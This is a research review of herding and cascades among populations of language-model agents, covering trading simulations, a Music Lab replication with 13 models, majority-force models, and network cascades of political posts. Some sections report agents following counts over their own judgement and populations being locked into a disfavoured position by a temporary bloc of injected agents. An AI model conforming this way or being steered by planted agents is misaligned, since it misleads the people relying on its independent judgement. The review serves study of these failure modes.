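### Bad for the trader, good for the price

Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets of 100 trades with the slow price. If all traders follow their own signals, the price converges on the true value. If they all make the most profitable trade instead, the median error shrinks faster, but the average error never disappears because in some runs they herd on wrong early signals. When the simulated traders had the language models' measured habits, the price ended within 5 points of the true value in all thousand runs. The worst error was 78 points when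 they had the human professionals' habits, and almost 100 when they had the habits of the models told when to herd.

This reverses Banerjee's herd externality. An agent that ignores the crowd loses some profit, but its trade adds evidence that later traders can use. Someone still has to combine the evidence, and in this experiment the market maker does so with an exact formula. A population of agents that post and vote may have no comparable way to combine it.

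Other experiments with language-model traders give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices stayed near the asset's fundamental value in a setting where human traders tend to produce bubbles. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that prices tracked fair value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random, provided the models' shared information was accurate. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices converged less well among language models than among people in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers.

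### Agents built to learn from earlier choices

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies agents designed to take the crowd into account. In each agent, a language model reads a text, such as a user's posts, and reduces it to a simple observation, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to combine this observation with a public belief, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the observation, and use the action to update the public belief.

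Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that, with probability 1, such a sequence ends in an informational cascade after a finite number of agents. If there are two possible answers, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each observation is right with probability p, the cascade starts when the public belief in an answer moves outside the range from 1−p to p. Agents then ignore their own observations, because no single observation can change their choice.

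In the demonstration, the language model Mixtral 8x7B looked for users who spread hate speech, and its observations were right 80% of the time. In one run, the agents started with a 34% belief in the wrong answer and still cascaded to it. With equal costs, two misleading observations in a row would be enough to cause this, since they raise that belief to 67% and then to 89%, past the 80% limit. A correct first observation would immediately start a cascade to the right answer. The chance of a cascade to the wrong answer from this starting point is about 5%.

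The herding comes from the Bayesian program, since the language model is never given the other agents' actions. This explains why the result differs so much from Hansen and Lee's, whose language models made the decisions themselves and mostly ignored the history. Models that are better at weighing evidence may therefore herd more. Shao and colleagues found that recent models can combine dependent reports almost exactly when given the figures. If such a model traded at the fixed price and understood the setting, it would copy whichever action was ahead by two.

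Jain and Krishnamurthy treat cascades as inevitable and look for ways to delay them. One way is to use a more accurate language model. With a 90% accurate model, agents keep using their own observations until the public belief reaches 90%. Another way is to share recent observations. An agent that sees its predecessor's observation as well as its own can have two 80% accurate signals that agree, which raises the 80% limit for a single signal to 94%.

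Their main proposal is for a central controller to have the agents publish their observations until the public belief crosses a threshold, and only then let them act on that belief and herd. The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with delay and the release of private data. If the agents belong to outside suppliers, the controller pays them to reveal what they observed and adjusts the payment as the public belief changes. Dasaratha and He's switch from random to popular posts has the same purpose. An operator could also use an expensive model for the early observations and a cheaper one later.

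### Networks that share beliefs

Agents can also tell one another how confident they are. Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne tested this in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. In non-Bayesian social learning, each agent repeatedly updates its belief on a new private signal by Bayes' rule, then takes a geometric average of its belief and its neighbours'. An agent at 50% with one neighbour at 90% moves to 75% if it gives both beliefs equal weight. The method is non-Bayesian because agents average their neighbours' beliefs without working out where those beliefs came from or whether the same evidence is being counted twice.

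Despite this shortcut, all agents converge on the truth under fairly mild conditions. Information must be able to travel from any agent to any other, at least one agent must have evidence against each false answer, no single signal can be conclusive, and no agent can start out certain that the true answer is false.

The researchers asked networks of 12 and 23 agents, all running gpt-oss-120b, to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a descriptive tag, such as "crime", and stated a probability for each film, then revised its probabilities after seeing its neighbours'. The larger network had a harder version, in which some tags were broken into single words and others came from the wrong film. To predict the agents' beliefs, the researchers asked the same model, in fresh conversations, how strongly each tag pointed to each film, and put the answers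 into the two-step rule.

Averaged over ten runs, the agents' beliefs closely followed the predictions and settled on the correct film in both networks. Firsova and colleagues chart the fit but don't state an average error. The gap between predicted and actual beliefs stayed roughly constant over the rounds. The prompts guided the agents through the same two steps as the rule, which probably helped. The correct film was *Pulp Fiction* both times, and every agent started with equal belief in all three candidates. The experiment shows that the agents combined evidence successfully, but not whether they would have tracked a different truth or recovered from a false early lead.

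Under the rule itself, agents eventually recover from a false lead because every new signal still counts. Suppose there are two possible answers, everyone starts out 99% sure of the wrong one, and each agent gives equal weight to all the others. If agents get new signals every round that are right 70% of the time, beliefs return to 50-50 after about 14 rounds on average. With signals that are right 55% of the time, it takes about 230 rounds.

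### How strong private evidence must be

In the 1992 model, more accurate private evidence makes a wrong cascade less likely to start but cannot stop one that has started.

If some agents ignore the crowd, accuracy matters more. Suppose a fraction c of agents back whichever answer leads, and the rest follow private signals that are right with probability p. When the wrong answer leads, the next agent picks it with probability c + (1−c)(1−p). By the response-curve test, the wrong answer can keep its lead if this is above one half, which happens when

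c > 1 − 1/(2p).

When agents' private signals are 55% accurate, lock-in becomes possible once 9% of agents copy the leader. This threshold rises to 29% when signals are 70% accurate and 44% when they are 90% accurate. Even with perfectly accurate signals, lock-in is possible if more than half the agents copy the leader.

Hansen and Lee's traders had private signals that were correct 70% of the time, so in a large enough population a wrong early lead can last only if they copy the leading option more than 29% of the time. With the fixed price and the standard prompt, they never copied it, so the correct option would win. When the prompt told them that following the herd was optimal, they did so in 87% of cases, enough for a wrong early lead to last.

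## Song recommendations by language models in parallel populations

Unlike the traders in the market experiment, who knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, agents that recommend songs have only their own taste to weigh against the crowd's. There is no correct song to recommend, so the measure here is how far visible counts move a population away from the independent baseline, and whether the population moves back.

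### Music Lab

The design comes from research on people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website that ran for five months in 2004 and 2005 and offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors. Most visitors came from a site popular with teenagers and young adults. Visitors chose a song by its title and band name, rated it while it played, and could then download it.

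A fifth of the visitors entered an independent world, where they did not see what others had done. The site divided the rest evenly among eight influence worlds, each of which displayed how often its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song. About 700 people entered each influence world and about 1,400 entered the independent one. Because the site assigned people at random and started every count at zero, the eight influence worlds amount to eight runs of the same process.

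Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid and in a random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, and in the influence worlds the most downloaded song was at the top.

In all sixteen influence worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller one, than in the matching independent world. Song popularity also varied far more between influence worlds than between two random halves of the independent world. Both effects were stronger in experiment 2. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but songs in between could reach almost any level of popularity. In the follow-up *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which used false download counts, most songs became as popular as those counts indicated.

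The comparison between the two experiments is less controlled than the comparisons within each. Experiment 2 changed the layout of the songs as well as their order, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in experiment 1. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the difference in recruitment mattered much.

### The songs that recovered

A final download count combines early and late choices, so it can't show whether a population's song ranking was moving back toward the independent world's ranking. In a 2019 analysis, van de Rijt split the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half, then correlated the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in experiment 1 and from 0.57 to 0.66 in experiment 2.

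Even people who ignored the counts would have produced a correlation below 1, because a few hundred downloads spread over 48 songs give a noisy ranking. Van de Rijt estimated this ceiling by drawing samples of the same size from the independent world. In experiment 1, the correlation in the influence worlds began about 0.20 below the ceiling and ended about 0.01 below it. In experiment 2, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.09. In the one world where the gap grew, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat the favourite of all the other worlds in both halves.

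His explanation is that early visitors tried only a few of the 48 unknown songs and often missed the best ones. Later visitors used the counts to choose what to play, but still judged the songs for themselves. People downloaded only 30% of the songs they played in experiment 1 and 40% in experiment 2, so a high count could get a song played but did little to get it downloaded if listeners disliked it.

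Human populations don't always recover. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a later experiment in which crowds answered knowledge questions. The crowds often locked in on the wrong answer for some questions but never for others.

### Thirteen models and 48 new songs

In October 2026, Farnoosh Hashemi and colleagues at Cornell and Stanford published a version of Music Lab for language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used the music generator Suno to create 48 new songs, so that neither the songs nor their reputations could be in any model's training data. Agents received only the titles and the lyrics, which were about 150 words per song.

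Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw the titles of all 48 songs and chose exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

There were three conditions. In the independent condition, agents saw the titles in random order with no counts. In the counts-only condition ("weak influence" in the paper), the order was still random, but agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In the ranked condition ("strong influence"), agents saw the counts with the songs sorted from most to least recommended, and were told about the sorting in the prompt. The counts stayed visible while agents read the lyrics.

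Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models, with every agent in a world running on the same model. For each model, they ran one independent world of 1,440 agents, eight counts-only worlds of 720 agents each and eight ranked worlds of 720 each, for a total of 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 overall.

### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

A song's market share is its portion of all the recommendations in its world. Its share in the independent world is used as the measure of its intrinsic appeal to that model. This appeal is narrow because agents choose what to read from the titles alone. A song with fine lyrics and a dull title gets a low share, and if high counts later led agents to read and recommend it, the measures below would show a departure from the model's taste.

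Divergence measures how far an influence world has moved from the independent one. If p is a song's share under influence and q its independent share, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

p × ln(p/q).

It is zero when the two sets of shares match. Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with an independent share of zero could otherwise make the sum infinite.

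Unpredictability measures how much songs' market shares differ between the influence worlds. A song's unpredictability is the average gap in its market share over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, and the overall figure is the average across songs.

Suppose there are two songs, A and B, and agents who see no counts split evenly between them. In three influence worlds, A gets 80%, 50% and 20% of the recommendations. The gaps between pairs of worlds are 30, 30 and 60 points, which average 40. B's gaps are the same, so unpredictability is 0.40. If A had taken 80% in all three worlds, unpredictability would be zero, but the shares would still differ from the even split, with a divergence of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

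With 48 songs, unpredictability can't exceed 2/48, or about 0.042, so the published figures look tiny. Multiplying them by 24 gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs for its shares to match another world's.

To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues used van de Rijt's method. They split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, correlated each half's ranking with the independent ranking, and checked how the correlation changed between halves.

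### What the agents recommended

Every model diverged from its own independent taste in both influence conditions. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level with counts alone and about four times with ranking. The gap between models and people narrowed because ranking affected people much more. Ranking raised the models' average divergence by 65%, while the two ratios imply that human divergence grew almost fourfold between the Music Lab experiments.

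The ninefold figure needs some care because divergence gives heavy weight to songs that almost nobody picks independently. A song that climbs to a 20% share adds 0.46 to the total if its independent share was 2%, and 0.92 if it was 0.2%. The models' independent choices were already more unequal than people's, with an average Gini coefficient (0 for equal shares, close to 1 when one song takes everything) of 0.45 against 0.19. The models therefore probably had more songs with tiny independent shares, which would inflate their divergence scores. Sampling noise has the opposite effect on the comparison. It inflates the human scores more, because a human world had only 800 to 1,000 downloads, while a world of 720 agents could produce 2,880 recommendations.

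The gap between people and models is smaller for unpredictability. Two random halves of an independent model population differed in about 7% of their recommendations. When the list was ranked, two worlds of the same model differed in about 37% on average for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and about 70% for the eight others. Worlds of people differed in at most about 35%. Three reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people with the ranked list, but all 13 models were less predictable than people when the list showed counts without ranking.

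Hashemi and colleagues also asked which better predicts a song's later popularity, its independent share or its share among the first 30 agents in the same world. The table gives each model's correlations for both predictors and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science and other areas. (R) marks a reasoning model.

| Population | Index score | Appeal, counts only | Appeal, ranked | First 30, counts only | First 30, ranked |
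|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | – | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (R) | 48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (R) | 39 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 (R) | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (R) | 19 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
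| GPT-5 nano (R) | 19 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Early choices predicted the outcome better than appeal did in 12 of 13 models with counts alone (all but GPT-5) and in all 13 with ranking. In the ranked worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the first 30 agents settled the outcome almost completely. Early choices also reflect appeal, so a high correlation in the last two columns doesn't show influence by itself. The evidence for influence is the comparison with appeal, which is conservative for the models because 30 agents give a noisier measure of early choices than the 1,440 agents in the independent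 world give of appeal.

The same noise lowers the figure in the human row. In experiment 1, thirty Music Lab visitors made only about 36 downloads, spread over 48 songs, so their choices could have predicted little. The gap between 0.32 for people and 0.8 or more for most models therefore overstates the difference in how strongly early choices influenced later ones.

The correlation between popularity and appeal was positive for every model in both conditions, averaging 0.58 with counts alone and 0.47 with ranking. But in the ranked worlds of four models it was below 0.2, so appeal explained less than 4% of the variation in market share.

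### Little sign of correction

In the split-half test, the models' changes were upward in some worlds and downward in others, and averaged close to zero in the ranked condition. Hashemi and colleagues call the result runaway cascades, meaning lasting departures that depend on early history and don't reliably correct themselves. This is closer to lock-in than to an informational cascade, because the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would have made the same choice if it had contrary evidence of its own.

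A change near zero can mean that a population is stuck or that it had little to correct. GPT-5 was already close to its independent taste, with an overall correlation of 0.82 in the ranked condition. For Gemma 3 4B, at 0.12, the same lack of change would mean that an arbitrary early ranking lasted. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that results from 720 agents don't establish what would happen after many thousands. In the urn with merit, the better option was certain to win eventually, but this could take far longer.

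Agents can correct a misleading count only if they reject popular songs after reading the lyrics, as Music Lab's listeners did with most of the songs they heard. If a model recommends nearly every song whose lyrics it reads, its recommendations will mostly repeat its choice of titles, and a title such as "Moonlight Laundry" gives an agent little reason to go against a count of 200. Following the count may even be a sensible way to interpret the task, because the prompt asks whether the agent would recommend the song to others, and the count is evidence of what others like. Hashemi and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and they found references to popularity in every log in both influence conditions.

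### Differences between models

Models with higher index scores herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 with counts alone, which narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. The correlations between score and unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline were −0.73 with ranking and −0.72 with counts alone.

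As a group, reasoning models diverged less than non-reasoning models, by a factor of 2.4 with counts alone and 3.2 with ranking. They also had much higher average scores, 32 against 11, so the experiment can't easily separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. The two groups' scores overlap only between 19 and 24, a range that includes two models of each kind. In the ranked condition, DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model, but GPT-5 nano did not. Measured by correlation with appeal, Claude Haiku 4.5, a non-reasoning model, stayed slightly closer to its own preferences than DeepSeek-R1 did.

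The thirteen models also come from only five developers, so they aren't independent cases. Larger models within a family weren't always more resistant. With counts alone, the correlation with appeal was 0.68 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.34 for the larger Gemma 3 27B.

### Temperature, longer lists and position

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the ranked condition after lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.7. The average divergence of the eight non-reasoning models rose from 1.62 to 1.75, and their order from least to most divergent stayed the same.

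Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four helped more. Average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with drops in all 13 models, which fits the idea that much of the harm from counts comes from their effect on which songs agents read. Unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020, and it rose from 8.6 to 13 times the independent baseline because the baseline fell proportionally more. Even with 12 songs, the most predictable influence population was 2.6 times as unpredictable as the least predictable independent one.

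When songs are ranked by popularity, the top song has both the highest count and the best position, so the two influences are hard to separate. In the independent condition, where order was random, most models chose about equally from all 48 positions. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favored songs near the top, and people favored them much more strongly. If the models behaved the same way when counts were visible, position explains little of their choices in the ranked worlds and a good deal of people's choices. But visible counts might make a model pay more attention to the top of a list. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by listing the least popular songs first.

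This doubt does not apply to the counts-only condition, where each agent saw the songs in a new random order, so a habit of choosing from the top could not favour any particular song. Every model's choices still moved away from its independent taste.

### How much the human comparison can bear

Hashemi and colleagues list several differences between the human and agent experiments and treat the human results as a rough benchmark, which seems right. People heard music and downloaded songs for themselves, while agents read text and recommended songs to others. People could play as many songs as they wished, and the median visitor played one, but every agent had to choose four. In the counts-only comparison, the agents also saw a list of titles, while people saw a grid on a web page. The ninefold gap in divergence can't be attributed to the difference between people and language models until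 people have done the same task with the same lyrics.

The populations also differ in make-up. Music Lab visitors varied in their tastes and in how readily they followed a crowd, whereas all the agents in a world shared one model. The personas varied the agents' stated preferences but not how the model responded to a count, so if that response is strong, it is strong in all 720 agents. A population that mixed models might contain enough resistant agents to offset the rest, but this experiment did not include one.

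Comparisons within a model avoid these problems because the songs, personas and prompts were the same with and without counts. The evidence that visible counts pulled all 13 models away from their independent choices, and made reruns diverge, is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any claim about how models compare with people.

### When agents can read everything first

Counts strongly influenced choices under the four-song limit, because an agent could not judge a song it had not picked. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) removed that limit. Each agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model than any in the song study. It received, in random order, the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and listed the ones it would read in full. There were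 ten communities of 100 agents each. Agents chose independently in five of them and saw earlier selections in the other five.

Agents who saw counts still chose fewer papers, 14.3 on average instead of 17.3, and the five communities together covered 73 papers instead of 90. But reruns differed much less than in the song study. Two independent communities differed in 7.3% of their selections, and two with counts differed in 10.6%. Part of that small gap is noise from the shorter lists. When Chupilkin equalised the number of selections, the figures were 8.7% and 10.7%. The steadiest of the 13 song models had a comparable figure of about 12% when agents could read 12 songs from a ranked list.

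The overall ranking of papers was almost the same with and without counts (rank correlation 0.95). This figure pools the five communities in each condition, which averages out their differences, and it is higher partly because a few dozen papers attracted little interest in either condition. It also measures agreement with the model's own taste, which differs considerably from economists' views of quality. Independent selections had a correlation of only 0.29 with citations and 0.04 with downloads.

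Papers of middling appeal were easy to promote. Chupilkin took 20 papers, each chosen by between 10% and 70% of independent agents, and ran 20 new communities of ten agents. In each community, a random half of these papers started with five selections and all remaining papers started with none. Agents chose the 20 papers 60% of the time when they were boosted and 14% of the time when they were not. The starting counts were rather artificial, since the papers that nearly every agent likes began at zero, but because the boost was assigned at random, it must have caused the difference.

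van de Rijt offers a scale for comparing this with people. He takes the later choices of the boosted option as a share of later choices with and without the boost, so that 50% means no influence and 100% means that nobody chooses it without a boost. Showing people a petition with over a million signatures instead of fewer than a hundred gives 52%. Giving crowdfunding projects four early donations gives 89%. Chupilkin's agents come out at 81%, and the advantage had not begun to fade by the end. It was 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five.

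A run of ten agents is short, however, and leads that arose naturally in the 100-agent communities did fade. After adjusting for each paper's overall popularity, a paper that was ten points ahead in one community among the first ten agents was about three points ahead among the remaining ninety. In the independent communities, the lead almost disappeared. Ten agents are too few to measure an early lead precisely, which makes the lead look less durable than it is. When the early lead was measured over the first 25 agents, a ten-point lead shrank to four or five points.

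## Predicting a population from how one agent responds to others

The song and article experiments had to use whole populations to measure the effect of visible counts. If an agent has no memory and decides only on what its prompt contains, a researcher can instead measure one agent's response curve by querying it hundreds of times at each count, and then calculate what a population of such agents will do. The calculation usually relies on mean-field theory, which replaces an agent's actual neighbours with the population average.

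This is hard to do with people but feasible with a language model, which can face the same choice two hundred times as if each were the first because every query can start a new conversation. Two research groups have used the method on quite different tasks, and their predictions were mostly accurate.

### Two meaningless labels

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026, first circulated in 2024) describes an experiment in which agents choose between two labels, "k" and "z", with no reason to prefer either. Half the agents start with each label. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the other agents and their current labels, and replies with the label it wants to support. It doesn't see its own label or remember earlier steps, and the prompt doesn't ask for agreement. Each agent chooses about ten times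 in a run.

Models choose some arbitrary names more often than others, and they choose "yes" over "no" so strongly that no adjustment removed the effect. The researchers therefore used letters and randomly swapped them between steps, so that the options were neutral and any consensus came from popularity alone.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Those running on Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards full agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

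### The majority force

Let m be the first label's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other label's share, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. In nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first label closely followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of the rest. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and a larger β makes it more likely to join the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, as it leaned slightly against small majorities.

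β is also the slope of the response curve at the halfway mark. A majority can therefore sustain itself when β is above 1, because the curve then rises above the diagonal just past 50%. These figures follow from the formula:

| Majority force (β) | Chance of picking a label that 60% hold | Share the leading label settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 62% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% |

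Full agreement requires a higher β than a lasting majority does. When everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other label with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has fewer than one dissenter on average only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach agreement, but for most models that force weakened as the list grew. Above a critical group size, the force is too weak and the time to reach agreement grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The "human scale" in the title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain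 about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose, because people in such groups know one another and these agents only read a list.

An early lead can still influence a group larger than its critical size. With β at 2, a population of 1,000 would almost never become unanimous, but about 980 agents would hold the same label. Chance determines which label, since the two are interchangeable. The threshold for lock-in is β = 1, which is much easier to pass than the threshold for full agreement.

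### When agents prefer one side

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", and tested nine models. Agents now had a preference as well as a tendency to conform, and one extra number in the formula was enough to describe it:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

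The bias h acts like an extra lead for the preferred position. If h is 0.2, an agent facing an even split behaves like an unbiased agent facing a 60–40 split.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an even split picks its preferred position 69% of the time, and a population that starts evenly split ends up with 99% holding that position. But if more than about 71% of agents start on the other side, the population settles with 94% of agents supporting the position they don't prefer, because the others do.

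Such a trap exists when β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, meaning that agents pick their preferred side 74% of the time when they see an even split. At β = 3, a population can be trapped even if its agents pick their preferred side 93% of the time at an even split. Strong conformity can override a strong preference, provided something creates an initial majority for the other side.

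De Marzo and colleagues observed this in groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B. When the agents started evenly split, they consistently settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% started on "biological sex classification", the runs split between the two positions, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents returned to renewable energy from every start. The formula predicts a trap for more than 60% of Gemma's pairs, about 60% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 30% of GPT-5 mini's. In a separate test, populations started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly distinguished the pairs where the population stayed there from those where it recovered.

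A temporary push can have the same effect as a lopsided start. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and then removed them, the 50 stayed with that position. For renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In the most vulnerable cases, the formula predicts that the number needed is less than a tenth of the population.

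"Misalignment" here means a departure from the position the same agents move to from an even start. That comparison is close to an independent baseline, but the agents in it still see a list of peers. The experimenters also created the adverse majorities themselves. Gemma's agents didn't drift into the disfavoured position from an even split, so the experiment shows that a bad majority can last but gives less evidence about how often one would arise.

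In both studies more capable models followed the majority more closely, whereas in the song experiment models with higher scores herded less. This may be because song lyrics give an agent something to judge, while a list of peers and two short labels give it almost nothing to weigh against the majority. Reasoning may also contribute, since De Marzo and colleagues ran all nine models in the second study with reasoning absent, switched off or at a minimum, and in the song experiment the reasoning models herded less.

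### Group size when agents meet in pairs

Larger groups don't always find agreement harder. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents meet in random pairs, each names one of two words, and both score points if the words match. An agent remembers only its last five meetings, so its prompt doesn't grow with the population. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose either word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated populations from those probabilities. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand practically always. Chance decides the outcome in small groups but averages out in large ones, where the outcome depends on how the agents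 respond to their memories. A lone agent's first choice can be a poor guide to that outcome. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay".

Large Llama populations never settled on "old" or "young" when any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) found that fixed neighbours could restore consensus, but only on the networks where agents had the most similar numbers of contacts. When the researchers kept each agent's number of contacts the same but changed its neighbours each time, consensus disappeared again. A calculation from population averages would miss this effect.

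### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

On most platforms an agent sees only the accounts it follows, and some agents follow far more accounts than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, built networks of 1,000 agents running on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, start a cascade by sharing a political post. Any agent that follows at least one sharer then reads the post, learns that m of the k accounts it follows support it, and answers yes or no to resharing it. The prompt describes the agent as a user who tries to maximise engagement. An agent that declines is asked again whenever another account it follows shares the post, and an agent that has shared can't undo it.

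Two of the four posts called for limiting or stopping migration, one for defunding the police, and one for everybody's right to own a gun. The researchers used two random networks, averaging two and five contacts per agent, and a third network averaging about six. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had over a hundred. For each post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions, or at each of nine fractions in one case.

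Separately, they measured f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares a post at a single exposure when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k they tested, with k up to 155, for a total of about two million queries per post.

An agent's probability of sharing a post depends on both the number and the proportion of its contacts that have shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts have shared, the probability is at most 0.01 for every post. When 20 of 100 have shared, the proportion is the same, but the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent becomes more likely than not to share when about 6 of 20 contacts have shared, or 9 to 15 of 50, or 12 to 18 of 152. As the number of contacts, k, grows, the required number of sharers rises while the required proportion falls.

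This differs from the weakening that De Marzo and colleagues found in large groups. Their agents chose between two labels, so every peer who didn't hold one label held the other. Here, the 80 contacts who haven't shared a post haven't opposed it, and the 20 who have may seem like a lot of support.

Newer models also respond to the number of peers when the proportion stays fixed. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to pick the missing word in a sentence, and told them that all the other participants had picked a particular alternative. When the alternative was a word the model sometimes wrote unprompted, one participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, though five were enough for nearly all of the increase.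 The effect vanished for words with a very different meaning, so it depends on a claim's plausibility as well as the number of peers.

### From one agent to a thousand

An agent may get several chances to share, one each time another of its contacts shares. If its probability of sharing is 0.1 with one sharing contact, 0.2 with two and 0.4 with three, the chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%, so an agent that ends up with three sharing contacts has a 57% chance of having shared.

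The mean-field step then links each agent to its contacts. Let q be the chance that a contact ends up sharing. It must satisfy

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σₖ wₖ A(k, q),

where ρ is the seed fraction and wₖ the chance that a contact has k contacts of its own. A(k, q) is the chance that such a contact shares when it isn't a seed and each of its other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. The measured curve enters through A. Since q appears on both sides, the calculation begins with q = 0 on the right, puts the result back in, and repeats until the value stops changing.

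Suppose every agent has three contacts, 10% of agents are seeds, and each of the others shares once two of its contacts have. Then q rises from 0.10 to 0.109 and settles at 0.111, and the cascade ends with 13% of the population having shared. If one sharing contact is enough, q rises from 0.10 to 0.27 to 0.52 and keeps climbing until everyone has shared.

With the measured curves, the same calculation gives the tipping point of each post, the seed fraction at which a cascade reaches half of all agents:

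| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs, about 6 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations, in which a language model made every decision, came close to the predictions. Their tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the network with five contacts and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs. The post on defunding the police spread slightly earlier than its curve predicted, and the post on limiting migration did too, but by less.

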